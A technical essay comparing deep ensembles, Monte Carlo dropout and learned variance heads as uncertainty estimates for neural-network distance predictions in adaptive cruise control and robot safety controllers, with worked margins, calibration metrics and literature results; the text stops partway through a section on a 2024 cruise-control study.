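# Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and learned variance as uncertainty estimates for predicted distances in safety-critical control

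## How a predicted distance and its uncertainty enter a safety decision

Mobile robots and cars with driver assistance often use a neural network to estimate the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. A controller uses this estimate, such as 18 metres, to brake, steer or carry on. The estimate is never exact, so the controller also needs a measure of how far off it may be. Engineers have three common ways to get one: train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ (a deep ensemble), run one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units (Monte Carlo dropout), or add an output that gives an error variance for each image (a variance head). In each case the controller receives a mean and a standard deviation, and if the standard deviation is too small, the car follows too closely.

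Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind a slower vehicle, is one example. Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, built a version that relies on two forward-facing cameras. Six networks each estimate the bumper-to-bumper gap from a pair of 224 by 224 pixel colour images. The training set contained 20,706 examples from the driving simulator Carla, with gaps between 1 and 25 m.

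The classical geometry shows why such estimates go wrong. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) gives the pinhole-camera formula D = f·H/h, where f is the focal length in pixels, H the real height of the object and h its height in the image. If the software assumes a car is 1.5 m tall but the car ahead is 1.35 m tall, every distance to it comes out 11% too long, so a true gap of 18 m is estimated as 20 m. Other methods use the point where the tyres meet the road instead of the vehicle's size, and for these a pitch of 2° can cause errors above 10% at ordinary following distances. A neural network does not apply these formulas explicitly, but it estimates distance from the same pixels.

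Overestimating a gap is much more dangerous than underestimating it by the same amount. If the estimate is 18 m, the car brakes a little early when the true gap is 20 m, but late when it is 16 m. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats underestimation as a loss of performance with no direct effect on collision avoidance, and overestimation as a "grave safety concern", because it invalidates every decision that depends on the distance. To get a strict upper bound on overestimation, the paper uses a laser-ranging algorithm simple enough to analyse mathematically. The intervals from neural networks are weaker because they give only a probability that the error stays within some limit.

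Very wide intervals would prevent most late braking, at a price. Traffic follows behind the car too. In 2019 the United States had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule in which the US vehicle-safety regulator required automatic emergency braking on new cars. The same document warns that false activations may cause hard braking for no reason and so lead to rear-end crashes. (Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the regulator now proposes to move the rule's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.)

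It is less clear how much harm needless braking does. In July 2026 the regulator closed an investigation into unexpected deceleration, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). For a robot, needless caution usually means lost capability. Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, describe a robot that refuses to enter a space with several obstacles close together. They still think overestimating uncertainty is better than underestimating it, which seems right for most machines that can safely stop.

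### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. In the simulation that Li and colleagues used, the lead car shrinks to a black pixel at gaps beyond 20 m. A car at 21 m and a car at 24 m then produce almost the same image. More images from the same cameras would not separate them, but a sharper camera would. Under the pinhole formula, an error of one pixel in h shifts the distance by roughly D²/(f·H), so the error quadruples when the distance doubles.

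Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more relevant training data would reduce it. Li and colleagues trained their networks on one lead vehicle, a Lincoln saloon, at noon in clear weather. They then placed a large red fire truck in front of the car, in heavy rain at sunset. This input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, and adding fire trucks to the training set would reduce the error. The part of the error caused by raindrops blocking the camera's view is aleatoric, because the drops hide information.

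The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the data. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation of a software library for neural models of physical systems, notes that some simulations contain no randomness. In those cases, a learned noise term instead captures the error that the model's mean cannot represent.

### The decision rule

Let μ be the predicted gap, σ its standard deviation and c the clearance that the car requires. If the controller treats the true gap as a Gaussian variable, the rule is to proceed only if

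μ − z·σ > c

where z is a number from the normal distribution that depends on how sure the designer wants to be. For a one-sided level of 95% it is 1.645. The product z·σ is the safety margin, the distance that the controller subtracts from the prediction to allow for error.

Suppose the predicted gap is 18 m, its standard deviation is 0.8 m and the required clearance is 16.5 m. The one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 × 0.8 = 1.32 m, so the lower bound on the gap is 16.68 m. This exceeds the required clearance by 18 cm, so the car may proceed. The margin is one-sided because only a gap shorter than predicted is dangerous. A two-sided 95% interval would use 1.96 and extend equally far in both directions.

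The margin is so small that the decision depends heavily on σ. Any standard deviation above 0.91 m would make the car slow down. Suppose the network outputs 0.8 m but its errors really have a standard deviation of 1.0 m. The controller then calculates a 3.0% chance that the true gap is under 16.5 m, but the actual chance is 6.7%. Falling short of this clearance doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because 16.5 m still leaves room to brake, but the designer no longer controls the risk level.

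The factor 1.645 also assumes that the errors are Gaussian. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives √(p/(1−p)) as the replacement for z when the shape of the error distribution is unknown, where p is the required probability. This factor follows from Chebyshev's inequality and equals 4.36 at 95%. The margin then grows to 3.49 m and the lower bound drops to 14.51 m, so the car has to slow down. Few designers would accept such a margin in traffic, so most keep the Gaussian factor. Others set the interval width from errors on held-out data, as conformal prediction does.

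### The same rule inside two controllers

Real controllers usually make more than a single yes-or-no choice. At each step, a controller using model predictive control (MPC) computes the best sequence of actions up to some horizon but applies only the first action (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*). The cruise controller of Li and colleagues plans three seconds ahead and recomputes every half second.

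Safety enters the plan as a chance constraint, a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability:

P(gap > c) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the accepted risk. For a Gaussian gap this is equivalent to μ ≥ c + z·σ, with z the normal quantile at 1 − ε. That is the decision rule again, now applied to every future gap in the plan. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) uses the same equivalence and adds that a designer can limit the average size of the worst violations instead of their frequency. This measure, the conditional value at risk, only changes the factor in front of σ. For the worst 5% of a Gaussian the factor is 2.06, which would lower the bound in the example to 16.35 m and make the car slow down.

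The approach predates its use with neural networks. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) tightened constraints using the variance from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) still uses the same quantile.

"Probabilistic safety" can refer to very different levels of risk, so the chosen levels matter. Li and colleagues required a gap of 15 m and set ε to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one, two and three seconds ahead, which gives z values of 0.84, 0.25 and −0.25. At three seconds the margin is negative, so the planned mean gap may be shorter than the required one. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* rules this out by limiting ε to at most 0.5.

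Li and colleagues loosened the constraint because the predicted gap becomes more uncertain over time. The controller infers relative speed from two successive gap estimates, and errors in speed add up. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8 m, their formulas give the predicted gap a standard deviation of 1.39 m after one second, 2.12 m after two and 3.30 m after three. A 95% level at three seconds would need a margin of 5.4 m. These figures may be too low, because the formulas add the variances of gap and speed as if the two errors were independent, although the speed comes from the same gap estimates. If the errors of successive images are independent, the one-second figure should be 1.79 m.

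A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the robot's state that is non-negative where the robot is safe. For the car it could be the gap minus the required clearance, h = d − c. The controller may only choose commands that satisfy

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle h may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. The method looks at one time step and so needs much less computation than MPC. For longer safety, Ataei and Dhiman note, it has to work together with a planner.

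When the left-hand side is uncertain, Ataei and Dhiman require its mean minus z standard deviations to stay above a small reserve. In the example, h is 1.5 m. Suppose that α(h) = 0.5·h per second, the reserve is zero and the controller sets the closing speed exactly. Without uncertainty, the car may close in at up to 0.75 m/s. With a standard deviation of 0.8 m in the gap, the limit at the 95% level falls to 0.09 m/s. Ataei and Dhiman's own robot has exact obstacle positions, and its uncertainty comes from learning how its body responds to commands. Their results therefore apply to distance estimation only by analogy, through the shared formula.

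Both controllers need a way to handle cases where no command satisfies the constraint. Li and colleagues let the plan violate the gap requirement in exchange for a penalty, so their formulation is equivalent to the chance constraint only when the violation is zero. Ataei and Dhiman first retrain the model on the same data and, if that fails, scale the uncertainty until a solution exists. Past a certain width, then, the software starts to discount the interval instead of acting more cautiously, and this can happen exactly when the input is unusual.

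### Measuring whether the intervals are right

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the predicted interval. For a two-sided 95% Gaussian interval, this is how often the true distance is within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. Intervals are calibrated when their observed coverage matches their stated coverage, so calibrated 95% intervals contain the true distance 95% of the time.

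An estimator can achieve high coverage simply by predicting very wide intervals. If all gaps lie between 1 and 25 m, an interval of ±24 m around any prediction in that range contains every gap, but a car applying the decision rule to that interval would never move. NVIDIA therefore recommends considering coverage together with sharpness, the mean predicted standard deviation. Between two estimators with the same coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more useful.

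Negative log-likelihood combines accuracy and width in one score. For a true value y the Gaussian version is

½·log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

averaged over all cases, and lower is better. The first term penalises wide intervals and the second penalises errors that are large relative to σ. Suppose the prediction is 18 m and the true gap is 17 m:

| Predicted standard deviation | Negative log-likelihood |
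|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 11.81 |
| 0.8 m | 1.48 |
| 8 m | 3.01 |

The score penalizes overconfidence far more than underconfidence. This suits a safety application, but it also means a few badly overconfident predictions can dominate the average.

Root mean squared calibration error measures calibration across many probability levels, such as 1% to 100% in steps of 1%. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each stated probability p and the observed share of true values inside the corresponding interval. If intervals at 50%, 80% and 95% contain the truth in 40%, 70% and 90% of cases, the error over those three levels is 0.087. An error of zero means perfect calibration at the levels checked. Like coverage, this measure does not penalize wide intervals.

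All of these are averages, and an average can look good even when the intervals fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose 900 test images show a car more than 10 m away and 100 show a nearer one. If the intervals contain the true gap in 98% of the distant cases and 68% of the near ones, overall coverage is 95%, but almost one interval in three is wrong at short range, where there is least time to correct a mistake. An average can also hide poor calibration on unfamiliar inputs. On a toy curve-fitting problem, one learned-variance method that Ataei and Dhiman tested had an overall calibration error of 0.133, which combined 0.067 on familiar inputs with 0.238 on unfamiliar ones.

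Two-sided coverage also counts errors in both directions equally. A 95% interval whose misses are all on the safe side gets the same score as one whose misses are all on the dangerous side. For a braking decision, the rate at which the true distance falls below the lower bound, broken down by range, is more informative.

### Two methods called "deep ensemble"

Studies of these estimators use the name "deep ensemble" for two methods. In a disagreement-only ensemble, each network predicts just a distance, and the interval comes from the spread of those distances. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network also predicts a variance, so the interval includes both noise and disagreement. According to Chua and colleagues, both methods capture epistemic uncertainty, but only the probabilistic ensemble also captures aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute the probabilistic version to Lakshminarayanan,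 Pritzel and Blundell, whose 2017 paper has "deep ensembles" in its title.

Later sources use the term "deep ensemble" inconsistently. Li and colleagues use the probabilistic version, as does *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), which forecasts pedestrians' paths. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) cites the same 2017 paper but describes an ensemble of networks without variance outputs. In NVIDIA's documentation, the term also refers only to disagreement between networks, unless the user adds a noise output. Ataei and Dhiman list "Ensemble" and "learned variance" as competing methods and cite the 2017 paper for both, although that paper combines them in one method.

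Whether an ensemble's member networks have variance heads can reverse a conclusion about it. Ataei and Dhiman found that the variance of their ensembles shrinks towards zero as training data accumulate, even when the data are noisy. This is a serious fault in an ensemble whose uncertainty estimate comes only from disagreement among its members. In a probabilistic ensemble, the variance heads can still supply the noise term. A result about "deep ensembles" therefore applies to another system only if the member networks in both systems have variance heads, or in both lack them.

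## The case for a learned variance output

A variance head supplies the noise term that a disagreement-only ensemble lacks. For example, the simulated lead car shrinks to a black pixel beyond 20 m. If its gap is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 25 m and the images all look the same, the best possible prediction is 22.5 m, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.44 m. Ten networks trained on plenty of these images would hardly disagree, because they would all predict about 22.5 m. A variance head trained on the same images would estimate a standard deviation of about 1.44 m, and training on more images would not reduce that estimate.

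On Ataei and Dhiman's curve-fitting problem, the learned variances approached the true noise level, a standard deviation of 0.29, while the variance of the ensembles and the spread of Monte Carlo dropout shrank towards zero. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein dropout*, explain why the spread of dropout shrinks: training on squared error pulls every thinned-out version of the network towards the same target, which directly reduces their spread.

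The variance head also needs far less computation than dropout sampling. Kendall and Gal (2017) report in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that it adds negligible computation to a depth network that takes 150 ms per image. Taking 50 dropout samples often made their predictions 50 times slower. On their hardware, that slowdown means 7.5 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a cruise controller that replans every half second.

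### The likelihood loss

Nobody can label an image with its error variance, because each image comes with only one true distance. Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), showed how to train the variance without such labels. They gave the network a second output with its own hidden layer, and an exponential function at the end keeps that output positive. They then assumed that the true value y follows a Gaussian distribution around the prediction μ:

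p(y | x) = exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

Here both μ and σ² depend on the input x. Training looks for the network weights that make the observed distances as probable as possible. If the errors are independent, the probability of the whole data set is a product over examples, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

L = Σ [½·log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)] + constant

This is the negative log-likelihood again, now as a training loss instead of a score. To find the best variance for one example, hold the residual e = y − μ fixed, write v for σ² and differentiate, as *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) does:

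∂L/∂v = 1/(2v) − e²/(2v²) = (v − e²)/(2v²)

The derivative is negative when v is below e² and positive when v is above it, so the loss is lowest when the variance v equals the squared residual e². If the predicted gap is 18 m and the true gap is 17 m, the best standard deviation is 1 m, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.42, compared with 1.48 for a standard deviation of 0.8 m.

One image therefore gives the head very little information. Suppose the network cannot distinguish three images, and its errors on them are 0.5, −1.0 and 1.5 m. The three derivatives sum to zero when v equals the average squared residual, 1.17 m², which is a standard deviation of 1.08 m. The head can thus learn a noise level from one measurement per image. Nix and Weigend point out that their update rule amounts to training a separate network with the squared errors as its targets.

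On artificial data with known, varying noise, 67.0% of Nix and Weigend's test errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two. An exact Gaussian would give 68.3% and 95.4%. The results were worse on real data, the fluctuating intensity of a laser, where 88.0% of errors on new points fell within two standard deviations, compared with 94.9% on the training points. The only known noise in that series was rounding error of at most half a unit, yet the predicted standard deviations reached 6.92. The variance output had mostly learned the model's own error, the same effect that NVIDIA describes for simulations without randomness.

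### Depth maps

Kendall and Gal's paper spread the method in computer vision. Their network outputs a distance and a log-variance s = log σ² for every pixel, with the loss

½·exp(−s)·(y − μ)² + ½·s

This is the same loss in a form that avoids dividing by zero and accepts any value of s. The depth experiments replaced the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which penalises the absolute error instead of the squared one. Without any labels marking where depth is hard to estimate, the network predicted high noise for distant points, reflective surfaces and edges where one object hides another, which are the places where depth estimates from a single camera usually fail.

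The factor exp(−s) also reduces the influence of noisy pixels during training, an effect Kendall and Gal call learned attenuation. On Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-scanned depths, the variance head reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, although the root mean square error stayed at 3.9. When Kendall and Gal trained on a quarter, a half and all of the images, the average learned variance changed little (0.506, 0.521 and 0.485), while the variance from dropout fell from 7.73 to 2.78.

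### Slow learning where the variance is high

The attenuation has a cost. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

so a high variance weakens the correction to the prediction. That is sensible if the image really is noisy. Early in training, though, an error may be large only because the network has not yet learned that kind of image. The head then raises the variance to match the error, the correction shrinks, and the error stays. Nix and Weigend already warned of this in 1994.

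In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve with very little noise. With squared error, it fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. With the likelihood loss, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates, and its predicted variance was high there, as if the error were noise in the data.

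Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), and the training software treats this factor as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β)

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains exactly as it would under squared error. Suppose one image has an error of 0.2 m and another an error of 3 m, and the head has already matched its standard deviation to each. The sizes of the gradients are then:

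| β | Image with 0.2 m error | Image with 3 m error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

Under the original loss, the image with 15 times the error gets one fifteenth of the correction. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, this setting cut the root mean square error of the predicted motion from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and improved the likelihood.

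The gain is less clear for distance estimation. On NYUv2, a standard set of indoor depth images, β = 0.5 lowered the root mean square error by less than 2%, from 0.385 to 0.379, but worsened the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. A controller that relies on σ loses more from the poorer fit of the predicted distribution than it gains from the small improvement in accuracy.

In a car, a badly fitted mean with a matching variance mostly reduces performance. A standard deviation of 3 m gives a one-sided 95% margin of 4.9 m, so the car slows down even though the network could have learned to estimate the distance accurately from the image. In another of Seitzer and colleagues' tests, on predicting how an object slides, networks trained with the likelihood loss learned poorly the physical interactions that mattered most for the task. The wide intervals may well occur in the situations where a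 robot most needs a good estimate.

### Later remedies

*CAAL* (2026) describes several kinds of newer methods that change other parts of the loss. Some replace the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, which assigns large errors a higher probability. Others have the network output the Gaussian's natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), instead of its mean and variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found this version much steadier on a simple test problem, though it needed more training steps.

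A more drastic option is to stop the variance from influencing the mean. The method from *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2023) blocks the variance gradients before they reach the mean output or the layers the two outputs share. The mean is then as good as in ordinary regression, but the shared layers may discard information that only the variance needs. For example, a raindrop on the lens may not help determine whether the gap is 17 or 19 m, but it may matter a great deal for how uncertain the estimate should be. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspect that this loss of information explains their own results, in which the method had the worst likelihood of the jointly trained heads on nearly all of ten molecular properties.

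Jordahn and colleagues also doubt that slow learning is a common problem. When they trained until the mean had converged, heads with the plain likelihood loss predicted about as accurately as ordinary regression. For estimating people's ages from photographs, the average errors were 4.86 and 4.88 years. They suggest that earlier researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best, before the mean had converged. This may explain many reported failures, but it can't explain the failure on the sine curve, where training ran for 10 million updates.

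### Variances that collapse

Jordahn and colleagues ran into a more dangerous problem. A large network can memorise its training data, including the noise. The residuals then go to zero and the loss's derivative with respect to the variance v becomes 1/(2v), which is always positive, so training pushes v towards zero at an accelerating rate. The network then predicts almost no uncertainty on unseen images, even though its errors there are as large as ever.

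This weakens the claim that a learned variance output keeps a realistic width however much data there is. The claim holds if the network cannot memorise the data. Ataei and Dhiman's toy network had 361 weights for 513 training points, whereas networks that process camera images usually have millions of weights.

The collapsed variances often still ranked the cases correctly from most to least certain, and multiplying them by one factor fitted on held-out data restored a usable size. A variance head trained in the standard way may therefore show where errors are larger but not how large they are.

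### Training the variance afterwards

Engineers can avoid both problems by training the mean first and the variance later, as Nix and Weigend did from the start. They trained the mean on one half of the data, froze it, and trained the variance on its squared errors on the other half. They used separate halves because the mean's errors on its own training data are too small. They then trained the mean and variance together on a fresh split.

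Ataei and Dhiman use a simpler version, based on a method called Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP). One network learns the mean. A second network then learns to predict the first one's squared error e² by minimising (v(x) − e²)², and its output v(x) serves as the variance. The mean was more accurate because the variance didn't affect its training. On the toy problem, its mean squared error was 0.107, against 0.263 when the two networks learned jointly. Despite its name, this version doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because it omits the original method's step of subtracting an estimate of the noise.

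Their published procedure for the combined estimator, which adds an ensemble to the error predictor, collects the errors on the same data used to train the mean. This does little harm when the network is small and data is plentiful, but with a large depth network it would bring back the collapse that Nix and Weigend's swap was meant to prevent.

Jordahn and colleagues' 2026 method returns to fitting the variance on held-out data. They freeze a finished network, fit a simple linear variance head to each internal layer, and average the resulting distributions. Earlier layers may still hold information about noise that the last layer has lost. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough to beat jointly trained heads. On the age photographs, the method's negative log-likelihood was 3.25, compared with 3.32 for the best joint method,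 β-NLL. The method lost to β-NLL on a table of California house prices.

*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to work from residuals, though it predicts quantiles (the values below which a given share of cases falls) instead of a variance. A quantile model that learns almost nothing from the residuals falls back to an interval of constant width, which is often tolerable, whereas one that learns almost nothing from the raw targets can produce a badly distorted interval.

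For an existing distance estimator, fitting the variance afterwards on held-out images looks like the best default. It does not change the mean predictions that have already been tested, and it requires few resources.

### A calibration term in the loss

Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021), in *f-Cal*, keep joint training but add a term that checks calibration across a whole batch of examples. For each prediction they compute the standardised error

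z = (y − μ)/σ

If the Gaussian intervals are right, these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The method draws groups of K values from the batch, adds up their squares and compares the sums with what theory predicts, a mean of K and a variance of 2K. With K = 100 the sums should average 100. If every σ is half as large as it should be, they average 400, and the loss rises. The full loss is

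(1 − λ)·(ordinary loss) + λ·(distance between the two distributions)

where λ sets how much calibration counts.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on depth estimation with KITTI, a set of recordings from a car. Compared with the plain likelihood loss, it reduced the calibration error of the z values from 2.39 to 0.07 on the paper's scale, and that of the sums of squares from 99.0 to 22.5, which is still far from perfect. The root mean square error rose by 2%, from 2.85 to 2.91. A version that measures the distance between the distributions differently raised it by 12%. They attribute this trade-off to noise that isn't really Gaussian, and on artificial data the loss of accuracy did shrink as the noise came closer to a Gaussian.

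They argue that no loss computed one example at a time can achieve calibration, which seems too strong. Over many similar images, the likelihood loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so with enough data and Gaussian noise it also favours calibrated variances. Real data sets rarely meet those conditions, and the extra term helps when they don't.

This check has two weaknesses for safety. It averages over the whole batch, so it can miss intervals that are too narrow at short range. It also uses training errors, so a network that memorises its data could pass and still be overconfident on the road.

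### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to every version is that the loss covers only the training examples. If none of them includes a fire truck, no term in the loss controls the variance for a fire truck. Bhatt and colleagues state that they assume familiar inputs and a well-trained model.

The head still outputs a variance for the fire truck, but it is extrapolating. With an exponential output, the log-variance is a weighted sum of the network's internal features. Suppose an ordinary image gives a standard deviation of 0.8 m, and the truck shifts the weighted sum by 2. The standard deviation becomes 2.17 m if the sum rises and 0.29 m if it falls. For a predicted gap of 18 m and a required clearance of 16.5 m, the car slows down with the larger value and proceeds with the smaller one. Two heads whose sums shift in opposite directions for the truck could have the same training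 loss.

The truck may also cause no shift. Jordahn and colleagues note that deep layers tend to keep only the information used for the prediction, so an unfamiliar input can have the same internal features as a familiar one. The network then predicts the same variance for both inputs.

Kendall and Gal trained a network on Make3D's outdoor scenes and tested it on indoor photographs. The average learned variance fell from 0.485 on outdoor test images to 0.461 on indoor ones, while the variance from dropout rose from 2.78 to 4.87. A slight fall is plausible because rooms are shallow and depth noise grows with distance, but the learned variance did not reflect that the network had never seen a room. They concluded that safety-critical systems also need epistemic uncertainty.

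Defenders of the variance head can reply that its predicted variance often does rise on new inputs. Jordahn and colleagues trained heads on one collection of small molecules and tested them on another. The heads gave an unfamiliar molecule a higher variance than a familiar one 40% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, depending on the training method and the property predicted.

For one of the energy properties, the plain jointly trained head scored 92% and the head fitted afterwards scored 71%, although the head fitted afterwards had clearly better likelihood on familiar molecules. An engineer choosing between them by likelihood would have picked the one that reacts less to new inputs.

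## The case for deep ensembles

A network trained only on images of one saloon car can learn to estimate distance from the car's height in the image or from the point where the tyres meet the road. Both methods give the right answer on the training images, but they disagree on a vehicle of a different height. If the saloon is 1.5 m tall and a truck is 3 m tall, a network that relies on height estimates 9 m for a truck 18 m away, while a network that relies on the tyres still estimates about 18 m. Comparing the two estimates shows that at least one is wrong, even if neither network outputs a variance.

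The main argument for deep ensembles is that networks that start from different random weights tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ where the data do not. Suppose five networks estimate distances of 17.8, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1 and 18.2 m for an ordinary image, and 15, 17, 18, 19 and 21 m for a truck. The mean is 18 m both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.14 m to 2.0 m and the one-sided 95% margin from 0.23 m to 3.29 m. If the car needs 16.5 m of clearance after subtracting the margin, it proceeds in the first case and slows down in the second.

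### The recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the usual form of the method. Each network has a variance head and trains with the likelihood loss. The networks start from different random weights and go through the data in different random orders. They never interact, so engineers can train them in parallel. An ensemble has five networks by default. At run time, the software merges the five outputs into one Gaussian, whose variance is the average learned variance plus the variance of the five means.

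Bagging, an older way to make networks differ, trains each one on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the results worse. Random initial weights and random data order made the networks differ enough without it. Their method also included optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the examples shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but this made no significant difference on the regression benchmarks.

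On eight of ten standard regression data sets, the ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood than the published figures for Monte Carlo dropout, though several of the differences lie within the error bars. Its root mean square error was worse on eight of the ten, which the paper attributes to training on likelihood instead of squared error. A distance estimator built this way may therefore give better uncertainty estimates but slightly less accurate distances.

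The same experiments also show which part of the recipe matters most. These are the negative log-likelihoods on four of the data sets (lower is better):

| Data set | Five networks without variance heads | One network with a head | Five networks with heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Power plant output | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein structure | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
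| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

On the first three, the variance head brings nearly all of the improvement and the other four networks add little. Intervals based only on disagreement between networks can be much too narrow. On a data set of songs and their release years, the 80% intervals from five networks without variance heads contained only 20% of the true values. All of these test examples resemble the training data, though. On a toy curve with 20 noisy training points, the extra networks helped most far from those points, and the case for using five networks rests mainly on inputs unlike the training data.

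### Why separate training gives more variety

Training moves a network's weights downhill on a loss surface with many separate valleys, or basins. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), networks trained from different random starts reliably end up in different basins. Dropout and similar methods perturb one trained network, so all their samples stay near the bottom of a single basin.

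In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes and compared separately started networks with several kinds of variation on one network. The weights of two separately started networks were practically orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. The two networks also disagreed about many more images than two checkpoints from one training run did. A path of low loss can connect two such solutions, but the predictions change along it, so networks with equal training loss can still behave differently.

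They then showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The average divergence between five sets of predictions was:

| How the five versions arose | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian fitted to recent weights, main directions only | 0.087 |
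| Gaussian fitted to each weight separately | 0.034 |

This comparison does not include dropout, but in a map of the networks' predictions on familiar images, the dropout samples stayed close to the network they came from. Fort and colleagues also varied the random initialization and the data order separately, and found that the initialization contributed more of the variety.

All of this concerns classification, where small differences can change the predicted label. It is good evidence that separately trained networks find different solutions, but it doesn't show how many metres apart their predictions would be for an unfamiliar vehicle. That depends on which cues the networks happen to have learned.

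### Anchored ensembles

Training often includes a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero to prevent overfitting. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) points out that in an ensemble this penalty also pulls every member towards the same solution. Without the penalty, the members stay varied but overfit.

Their remedy gives each member its own target. Before training, member j draws a full set of anchor weights a from a prior distribution, which describes plausible weights before any data arrive. Its loss is then

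(1/N)·Σ (y − μⱼ)² + (1/N)·Σ γ·(θⱼ − a)²

where N is the number of training examples, the first sum runs over the examples and the second over the weights θ. The factor γ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of that weight. As examples accumulate, the second term shrinks relative to the first. The data then decide the weights that affect the training predictions, and the anchors decide the rest. Far from the data the members keep the variety of the prior.

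Consider a single weight with prior variance p, and let v be the variance that exact Bayesian updating would leave after training. If both distributions are Gaussian, the trained weight is a weighted average of the value that best fits the data and the anchor, with the anchor's share equal to v/p. Anchors have variance p, so the trained weight has variance (v/p)²·p = v²/p across members. If the data do not constrain the weight, v equals p and the ensemble gives the correct variance. If the data reduce the variance to p/4, the ensemble gives p/16, so its standard deviation is half the correct value. Anchored ensembles are therefore most reliable on completely unfamiliar inputs, and their spread can be too narrow on partly familiar ones.

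Pearce and colleagues argue that large networks contain many unconstrained weights, for example those behind hidden units that stay inactive on all the training data. In experiments consistent with this, they trained five-member ensembles on pictures of clothing and fed them random noise. Confidence was at least 90% for 14.3% of the predictions with the penalty towards zero, 4.5% without any penalty and 0.6% with anchors.

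On regression, anchored ensembles had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood than the 2017 recipe on the least noisy data sets (0.37 against 1.18 for yacht resistance) and a higher one on the noisiest (3.60 against 3.35 for the songs). The anchored networks had no variance heads, which probably explains why they did worse on the noisiest data. Ataei and Dhiman saw a similar pattern on their toy curve. Anchoring cut the calibration error from 0.474 to 0.196 on unfamiliar inputs, but only from 0.544 to 0.491 on familiar ones.

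### The cruise control study

Li and colleagues' 2024 cruise controller is the closest test of the full deep-ensemble method on a predicted distance. Besides having different random starts, its six members each use a different image network (ResNet50, GoogLeNet, AlexNet, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet or VGG16) and train on their own random 80% of the 20,706 examples, with the rest used for validation. The image network turns each of the two camera pictures into 1,280 numbers, and a small network with 512 hidden units uses these to predict a gap and a variance.

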